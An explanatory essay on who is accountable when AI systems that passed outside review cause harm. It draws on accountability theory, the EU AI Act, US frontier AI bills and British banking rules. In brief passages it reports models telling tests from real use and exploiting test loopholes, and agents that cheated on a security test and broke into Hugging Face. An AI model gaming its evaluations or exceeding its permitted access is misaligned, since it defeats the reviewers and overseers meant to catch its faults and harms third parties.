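# Who answers when externally reviewed AI causes harm

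## What accountability means when outsiders review an AI system

External oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the review of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by people outside that company. It usually involves four kinds of organisation. A developer builds the system. A deployer, such as a hospital that buys software to read scans, uses the system in its own work. A reviewer tests, audits or certifies the system or its developer. A regulator is a public authority that enforces the rules or supervises the reviewers. Most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though some governments now require outside review by law.

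A system can pass review and still do harm. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. When a reviewed system causes harm, people ask who should have prevented it, who must explain it and who must pay, and they tend to call all of these "accountability".

### An actor, a forum and consequences

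In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, compared the popular use of "accountability" to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower definition to test whether a given European Union official or agency was accountable at all. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question and judge the actor's account, and the actor may face consequences. Either party can be a person or an organisation.

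Suppose a developer has to report a serious malfunction to a regulator. The regulator asks why the company released the system with a known fault, finds the answer inadequate, and may fine the company or order a repair. This example has all the parts of the accountability model. If the regulator could do nothing but file the report, the developer would only be supplying information.

Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. A regulator that investigates ten malfunctions and penalises nobody has still held the developers to account, provided it could have penalised them. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually expose bad management and leave it to parliament to put pressure on a minister. By the same reasoning, an AI reviewer with no power to punish can serve as a forum if a regulator or a court will act on its findings. The obligation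 to give an account can also be one the actor took on freely, as in a voluntary audit.

Under this definition, accountability concerns past conduct. A rule that forbids release until a reviewer approves applies in advance, and Bovens would class it as control, a wider category that also includes orders and financial incentives. He admits that the two are hard to separate in practice, since an actor that expects hard questions later will change its plans now. Review before release is a borderline case because the reviewer judges a product that has not yet hurt anyone, but often by asking how the developer built and tested it.

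Accountability differs from responsibility, which means having a task, or deserving blame for how one did it. A test engineer who skips a safety test that was her job is responsible for the omission even if nobody asks about it, but she is accountable only if someone can make her explain. The political theorist Dennis Thompson draws a similar distinction in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). He treats people as responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it and accountable if they have to answer for it, and he argues that incentives weaken when the two fall on different people.

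Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and it may pay without explaining anything. Writers often conflate liability and responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A discussion only of who must pay leaves out the duty to answer.

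Transparency is disclosure, so a developer that posts its test scores on a website is transparent. But it answers to no one if no particular body examines the scores and it faces no consequences when they prove wrong. Bovens treats openness as something a forum needs, not as a substitute for the forum.

### Why AI strains the model

The model assumes that a forum can find the right actor. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that this is hard in government because so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether that person acted knowingly and freely.

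Whether anyone can be held accountable can depend on whether investigators ask who caused the harm or who failed to take precautions. In his 2014 article Thompson points out that nobody may count as the cause of "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but investigators may well find who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, an executive who did not foresee a particular crew's shortcut has a weaker plea of ignorance, because some patterns of fault are common enough that any competent manager should expect them. Thompson concedes that the damage from a disaster can still exceed what the individuals together could fairly answer for. Courts often avoid searching for individuals at fault by pursuing the organisation itself, which Bovens calls corporate accountability. Thompson accepts penalties on organisations but objects to stopping there, because every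 member is then equally guilty or equally excused.

AI development increases the number of people who may share responsibility for a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) traces the stages of building and using a machine-learning model. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, others train it many times and select a version, and others monitor it in use. Bias can enter with the data and grow during selection. Many builders also start from a general-purpose model trained by another company, which itself involved many people. If that model then does harm in a specialised use, the fault may lie with the company that failed to state its limits or with the company that failed to check them. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

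Tracing harm to its source is harder still with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In an interview for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits a job among thousands of subordinate agents and leaves no chain of decisions that a person could easily reconstruct. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best methods of one common type identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in only 14.2%. It proposes that agents sign every message and that an auditor rerun the incident with suspected causes removed. The strongest guarantees of this approach hold only if all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel.

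Many hands is also the first of four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996 and revisited with Cooper and colleagues in 2022. The second is the "bug". Programmers may speak of errors as inevitable in software, which makes a careless mistake look like nobody's fault. This excuse is more plausible in machine learning because statistical methods do make some unavoidable errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with a tested accuracy of 94%. When it misreads a patient's scan, the developer can reply that some misreadings were always expected. That may be true, but it may equally hide the fact that the model performs worse in clinics than it did in testing.

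The third barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, because the bullet helps cause the harm but intends nothing. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2024, shows how tempting it has become to blame the computer. Farrar recounts that the chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written code to produce those answers. Weinstock and two colleagues nonetheless propose treating such a system as the law treats a dog with a known owner, so that the agency or company behind it must correct its errors and compensate anyone it harms.

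Nissenbaum calls the last barrier ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights of owners while disclaiming responsibility, chiefly through terms of service that a customer accepts by opening a package or clicking a button. The contract shields the company even when everyone knows whose product failed.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), goes beyond these barriers and argues that for some harms there is no responsible person to find. He starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. This principle works well for ordinary machines. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it takes responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

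A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to passenger traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The lift had altered its own settings since it was built, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the wait. Matthias concludes that if nobody had enough control over the lift, nobody can justly be held responsible. He argues that society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

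In his view, testing does not close the gap, because people can discover what a neural network has learned only by giving it trial inputs and observing the outputs, and a good average score does not guarantee that the next output will be correct. This is awkward for reviewers, whose evidence comes largely from such tests.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without proper warning of the dangers. That concession applies widely. Farrar reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source platform, which surprised the people who had made them. Their surprise may clear them of intending the break-in, but they controlled how the test was set up, and whether they took enough care with it is still an open question.

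Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that there is "responsibility abundance" rather than a responsibility gap. His central example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but he would be wrong to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents an explanation if they ask for one. Kiener generalises that a person must answer for a harm, whether or not they were at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. When a self-driving car crashes, the engineers, testers, regulators and users can all meet this test. The practical problem is that nobody can call all of these people to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

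Matthias and Kiener are partly answering different questions. Matthias asks who can fairly be blamed or held liable, while Kiener asks who owes an explanation and leaves the inquiry to determine whether anyone was at fault. Kiener's position fits Bovens's model better, because an actor can have to justify a decision to release or approve a system whether or not it could have foreseen the particular error. His position is weaker when applied to reviewers. A reviewer's typical mistake is to miss something, and Kiener sets aside the difficulties that omissions raise for any view that ties responsibility to causes. However, a reviewer that issued a certificate did act, and the deployer may have gone ahead because of that certificate.

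### What a reviewer adds

An outside reviewer is one more party that can catch an error. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits outsiders, including academics and journalists, with some of the most striking discoveries of harm from algorithms. In one of its examples, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an outside body with an official role, had tested commercial facial recognition products regularly for years without measuring how errors differed between demographic groups. It began doing so in 2019, after the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit exposed the problem, and found that the products could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

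A reviewer is one more party that others can blame. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum when it questions the developer and an actor when the regulator questions it. Bovens describes similar chains in parliamentary government, where a minister calls civil servants to account and then answers to parliament. He also describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an actor faces several forums that apply different standards. A developer might satisfy a reviewer who checks compliance with a technical standard, but a court might still find that the developer did not take reasonable care.

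Du and Chen, writing about factory robots, observe that after an accident the robot's vendor, the algorithm provider, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator each have reason to blame the others. An outside reviewer adds one more party to this list. Thompson, who favours new oversight bodies, admits the irony of addressing a problem of many hands by adding more hands. He argues that the new bodies would have oversight as their only task and no conflicting interests. He is warier of adding layers of overseers, because each layer tends to repeat the work of the one below, and someone can always ask who oversees the top layer.

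The harder problem is that each party may rely on the others before anything goes wrong, and doing so can look sensible to each of them. A developer may test less thoroughly if it expects the reviewer to find what it missed. The reviewer may accept the developer's data, and the deployer may accept the reviewer's certificate instead of running its own trials. The regulator may then take the lack of complaints from all three as a sign that the arrangement works.

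Suppose a developer's tests miss one dangerous fault in ten, and a reviewer's tests do the same. If the tests are independent, about one fault in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer only reads the developer's results, close to one in ten still gets through, even though both have approved the system. If the developer also relies on that reviewer and lets its own tests slip until they miss three in ten, the public is worse off than it was without a reviewer.

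Parts of this pattern have occurred. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data when assessing medical devices that use AI. Thompson writes that before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks used high marks from credit rating agencies to persuade investors that securities were safe, and that investors had no incentive to pay for their own ratings. Several agencies oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and none had overall authority. Thompson thinks this probably contributed to the disaster. But the rating agencies also depended on the banks for their income, and the main drilling regulator suffered from corruption. These cases make it plausible that layers of oversight lead each party to rely on the others, but they have too many causes to show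 how often an added reviewer makes the other parties less careful, or by how much.

### An invented case: the bank's AI agent

A developer builds an AI agent that can move money between accounts. A private reviewer licensed by a regulator examines the agent and passes it. A bank then deploys the agent, which makes wrongful transfers that cost the bank's customers 10 million dollars.

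## Which duties fall on developers, deployers and reviewers

The duties of the developer, the reviewer and the bank in this case depend on where they operate, what the agent does and how large its developer is. The European Union regulates AI mainly by use, so it imposes more duties for software that ranks job applicants than for software that sorts holiday photographs, and some of those duties fall on the employer. American laws on frontier AI regulate mainly by size, so they apply to the companies that train the most capable models and place almost no duties on deployers.

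These rules differ on whether a reviewer must judge if a system is safe or only check if the developer kept its own promises. They also differ on whether anyone has to fix a fault that the reviewer reports.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls the developer a "provider" and gives it most of the duties for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The provider has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, document its design and build it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs.

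Article 26 mostly requires deployers to use AI systems carefully. An employer that ranks applicants with a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and appoint competent people to oversee it, with the authority to intervene. The employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months and make sure any data it feeds in are relevant. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the national authority. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using the system.

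This division partly settles Cooper and colleagues' question of which company is at fault when a model does harm in a specialised use. Suppose a ranking system works badly for applicants who have taken career breaks. The provider has breached its duty if it knew this and left it out of the instructions, while the employer is in breach if it ignored a warning that the instructions contained. Fault is harder to assign when the provider never looked for the weakness, because the employer then has no warning to follow and may lack the data to notice the pattern itself.

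A company can also move from one role to the other. Under Article 25, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which then remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

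The last rule matters most for general-purpose AI. A company that licenses a chatbot to answer customers' questions and then uses it to screen job applicants has created a high-risk system, even if it has not changed the code. The company takes on all of the provider's duties, and the original developer is no longer the provider of that system.

A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. If these rules had covered Matthias's adaptive lift, its manufacturer could have specified how far the lift might alter its own settings, and changes within those limits would not have required a new assessment. The Act thus makes the manufacturer consider a machine's future behaviour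 before selling it, although Matthias would reply that the limits are only as good as the manufacturer's ability to predict how the machine will behave within them.

The original developer must normally give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. But under Article 25, the developer does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore put that restriction in its terms of service, and a customer who ignores it takes on all the duties of a provider with few of the documents needed to meet them. In principle the customer should then abandon the project, since it cannot complete the assessment. But a small company may not realise that it has become a provider.

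Most of these systems can reach the market without external review. For nearly all the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents and signs a declaration of conformity. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the harmonised European standards. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, a reviewer that a member state authorises to certify products. AI in a regulated product follows that product's approval procedure, which may also require a notified body.

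When a notified body takes part, it judges the system against the Act's requirements rather than the provider's own plan. It reads the technical documents, can demand more tests or run its own, and issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. A provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the provider does not fix the problem by the notified body's deadline, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. National authorities can also order a recall themselves. For a large company, fines for breaching these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

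These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Their providers must test the models, including by simulated attack, and reduce any "systemic" risks they find. The Act does not require a notified body to assess these models, though a face-recognition system may need a certificate before anyone can sell it. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, so outside review is mandatory only when the Office decides to carry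 one out.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have based their first rules for frontier AI on developers' own safety plans. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on frontier rules that centres on having companies implement and publish safety frameworks. These documents explain how a developer identifies catastrophic risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it does to stay below that level.

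California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. A developer is "large" if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it must send the state summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for models it uses internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. Revenue matters in both laws only for the "large" category, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so a company with little revenue that trains a frontier model still has some of the lighter duties.

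Neither law requires an audit, but SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess risks. The report on a new model must also state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could satisfy this reporting rule by truthfully stating that no outside evaluators took part in testing that model.

The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, by up to 1 million dollars per violation in California and up to 3 million for repeat violations in New York. This gives the framework some legal force, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises to stop a release whenever its model exceeds a strict danger score, and a competitor promises only to "consider" such results. If both release models that exceed that score, perhaps only the first has broken the law. State officials would also have no auditor to detect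 violations, so they would have to learn of them from the company's own reports, a complaint or an incident. In California, SB 53 protects staff who report dangers, which may help.

The Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, which became law in July 2026, requires a yearly outside audit from 2028 but gives the state no explicit right to read the unredacted report. Some redactions are sensible, such as keeping a passage that explains how to get past a model's safeguards off a public website. But an official could use that same passage to tell whether the safeguards had failed, and the developer has an interest in how much of it is redacted. The state might use its general powers of investigation to obtain the full text, but it would first need a reason to suspect that something important was missing.

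### Two reviews in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would separate checking a company's promises from judging whether those promises are good enough. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version, which went to committee on 23 July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license the reviewers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

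The first review is a yearly compliance audit. It would apply to any "large" frontier developer, meaning one that has taken in more than 50 million dollars and spent at least 1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for what a framework must cover, which would limit the developer's ability to write itself an easy one. Even so, an auditor who found that a company had tested every model as promised and released only those below its chosen danger score would have to report compliance, because the audit would not cover whether that score was too generous.

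An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private reviewer licensed by the Under Secretary, would make that judgement in the second review. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need this review. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its handling of known risks are adequate, both for models the company releases and for models it uses only internally.

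The bill defines safeguards as "adequate" if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of several kinds of disaster, such as a cyberattack, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

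The comparison could be very permissive. If a model had a 1% chance of causing 100 billion dollars of damage, the expected loss would be 1 billion dollars, and a reviewer who expected 2 billion dollars of benefits could find the safeguards acceptable. Another reviewer might refuse to treat such a disaster as an ordinary cost, or might doubt the benefit estimate, which would probably come from the company. The people harmed may also not be the people who benefit. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and how permissive the comparison is in practice would depend heavily on them.

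The review itself would run in a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report identifies any deficiencies and recommends corrective actions.
2. Within 14 days of receiving it, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about those recommendations.
3. Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether the actions are adequate.
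4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report itself.

Sending the first report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from negotiating the findings before the government sees them. The later opinion lacks this protection because it reaches the government through the developer. A developer that omitted or misdescribed the opinion would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the Under Secretary could demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials at any time.

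Deadlines would be shorter when circumstances changed. For example, if an IVO concluded that a model could defeat safeguards it had already approved, it would have seven days from that conclusion to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer. The developer would then have seven days to reply instead of 14. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example to replicate an IVO's findings or check whether a company had carried out its repairs.

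The July text is less definite about repairs. It requires the developer to describe what it will do and penalises a failure to reply, but nothing in the review cycle directly requires the developer to carry out every recommendation. If a company replied that it intended to do very little, the IVO could call this inadequate, and the Under Secretary would then hold a signed opinion that a very large developer had inadequate safeguards. The effect of that opinion would depend on rules that the bill directs the Under Secretary to write on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

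The bill provides a stronger power for emergencies. An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines such a risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a risk can be present long before any harm occurs, the Secretary might argue that the power reaches well beyond the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which suggests harm within days. The ordinary meaning would exclude a company with poor safeguards whose models had not yet come close to a disaster. A developer would surely dispute the broader reading, and the answer could determine whether the bill can force repairs in the most common kind of bad case.

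Information from the compliance audit reaches the government by a different route. The auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General. The drafting is untidy because the audit provision gives both officials access only to the redacted report, while a general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form. If the general rule governs, the Under Secretary would have the explicit access to unredacted reports that Illinois lacks, but the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits, would not have it under the audit provision.

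An auditor's finding that a company didn't follow its framework would also matter more in one respect than a finding that the framework was inadequate, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, for which the Attorney General could seek daily penalties and a court order. As in California, a company that followed a weak framework would be safer from those penalties than one that failed to follow an ambitious framework. The IVO is meant to catch weak frameworks, but only at the very large companies. The bill would let the Under Secretary revoke the licence of an IVO that missed a failure, though it would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits.

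Representative Lori Trahan has since introduced a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it still relies on IVOs and would let the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It would not override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit. The revision has lost its Republican support for now. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, has not formally signed on, although Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the bills' general structure but not the deadlines and replies within the review cycle, so the steps above come from the July text.

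Two competing proposals deal more directly with who must act. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so an unfavourable review could stop a release without proof of an emergency. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. This would remove the doubt about whether the reviewer is checking a promise or the system. But most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, and Congress has passed none of the three bills.

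### The White House deadline for hiring auditors

In September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement that sets a date for the companies to hire an outside auditor. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and as a continuation of self-regulation.

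The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreed that by 31 December it would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. The news outlet Semafor first reported the deadline, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* attributes its account of the meeting to the White House.

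This auditor's job sounds broader than the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, since monitoring a model's safety involves more than checking whether a company followed its plan. But the deadlines are in an odd order. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. They are therefore due to hire auditors before the deadline for the standards those auditors might be expected to apply. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and decide later what the auditor will examine.

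Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding, and Faisal notes that it carries no penalty for missing a deadline. A voluntary commitment can still create accountability in Bovens's sense, and the task force can ask a company in January why it has no auditor. But any consequence for lacking an auditor, or for ignoring an auditor's findings, would have to come from outside the accord, such as from political pressure or the threat of a new law.

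The table lists the tasks under each set of rules. "None" for deployers means that the law or agreement gives them no tasks, though other law still applies to them.

| Rules | Developer | Deployer | Outside reviewer | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Meet the Act's requirements, complete a conformity assessment, monitor after sale | Follow instructions, oversee use, keep logs, stop if the system is dangerous | For some biometric systems and products, a notified body checks compliance with the Act | Provider must correct or withdraw the system; authorities can order it to |
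| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models | None | None required | State can seek penalties for violations |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | None | None required | State can seek penalties for violations |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Undergo a yearly audit from 2028 | None | Carry out the audit | State has no explicit right to the unredacted report |
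| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (July bill) | Hire an auditor; publish a redacted report | None | Judge whether the developer followed its framework | Attorney General can seek penalties and a court order |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO review (July bill) | Give access; answer each report | None | Judge whether the safeguards are adequate | Developer must reply; Secretary can suspend a model if the risk is imminent |
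| White House commitment | Set up a monitoring team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | None | Monitor model safety | No penalty |

### The duties in the bank case

Most of these reviews would not apply to the bank's agent. Moving money between accounts is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the developer would not need a notified body and the bank would have none of the Article 26 duties. The agent would become high-risk if the bank began using it to decide which customers should get a loan, because assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list. If the developer had sold the agent only for transfers, the bank would then become the provider under Article 25 and could carry out the conformity assessment itself.

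In the United States the size of the loss matters, because the FRONTIER Act's property damage threshold for a catastrophe is 1 billion dollars and the customers lost 10 million. An IVO considers what could happen as well as what did, so the same fault might concern it if more than a hundred banks used the agent and all suffered similar losses. Even then, lawyers could argue over whether simultaneous errors at a hundred banks were a "single incident". If they were not, an IVO could find the developer's safeguards acceptable without examining whether the agent sends money to the right account.

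The bill would not require the bank to run that check either. It uses "deploy" to mean a developer making a model available to others, and its duties on frontier models apply only to developers. In the invented case, the reviewer examined the agent itself before a bank used it. None of the American frontier laws described here requires such a review for ordinary financial losses. What the reviewer had to check would therefore depend on its licence and contract, and the bank's duty to prevent wrongful transfers would come from banking law and its agreements with customers.

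## Which people inside a company answer

Almost all the duties described so far fall on companies. If a developer breaks its own safety framework, the company pays the fine, and the executive who approved the breach may lose nothing. Some laws make a named manager responsible for an activity in advance, or require an executive to sign a statement about it. Without such a law, a regulator, prosecutor or injured person has to show that an individual's own conduct was unlawful. This is often easier with junior staff, since an engineer wrote the code and an operator was present at the accident, while an executive may only have set a budget or failed to ask a question.

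### Named managers in British banks

Britain created its Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA supervises banks and insurers jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

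Before a bank appoints someone to one of the listed senior roles, it asks the regulators for approval and submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the areas that person will manage. The head of operations, for example, is responsible for the bank's internal technology. The bank must resubmit the statement when the person's job changes significantly. It also keeps a map of how responsibilities are divided among its managers.

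If the bank later breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the manager as well as the bank. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) lists what they have to prove:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

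An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament replaced it in 2016. Reasonable steps are those a competent manager would have taken in the same job, at the same time and in the same circumstances. The FCA asks, among other things, whether the manager considered the available information carefully, supervised the people to whom she delegated work and sought independent expert opinion where appropriate. It also reads emails and minutes to find out who was in charge in practice, so a bank cannot protect an executive by leaving a task out of her statement.

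Suppose the bank in the invented case is British. Its head of operations could point to the reviewer's approval of the AI agent as the independent opinion the FCA expects. That would help her, but the FCA could reply that she never asked what the reviewer had tested, or that she let the agent handle larger sums without assessing the risk. The FCA would also have to prove that the bank broke a rule, and a loss of 10 million dollars does not prove that by itself.

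The closest real case is a failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new system run by a sister company, which disrupted service for many of its 5.2 million customers. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise that supplier. He had accepted, without enough scrutiny, its assurances that it was ready. The PRA used one of the regime's conduct rules, which set standards of behaviour for individuals. An executive who accepted an AI developer's assurances in the same way could expect similar questions.

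Penalties like Abarca's are rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained through a freedom of information request. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. That fine went to Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The law firm Browne Jacobson lists another fine for Staley in 2025, for not dealing openly with the FCA about Jeffrey Epstein. Neither fine was for failing to prevent a breach by the bank. Another law firm, Linklaters, says about one in 5,000 senior manager roles is under open FCA investigation. The figure is that low partly because the regime was extended to tens of thousands of smaller firms.

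Few penalties could mean that managers have become more careful or that the regulators seldom act, and the evidence on conduct does not show which. In the PRA's survey, 94% of the senior managers who took part said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, but they were answering their own regulator. Larger or more frequent pay cuts after failures would have been stronger evidence, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had led to them. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, concludes that the regime could improve banking culture but that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" are holding it back.

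The British government wants to loosen the rules. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) finds that several statutory requirements have not further improved governance or conduct. The Treasury plans to move the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities out of statute and let the regulators set their own, as part of an effort to halve the regime's administrative burden. A bill would also let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The Treasury objects mainly to the paperwork and intends to keep individual accountability. For AI, the regime's best-supported benefit is a modest one, which is that investigators start after a failure with a document showing whose job it was.

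### Executives who sign for the accounts

The United States took a different approach in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They must also confirm that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

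The words "to their knowledge" protect an executive whom subordinates have deceived. The statement about controls limits that protection, because in it the executive certifies that a system exists to bring such information to senior management. Under section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

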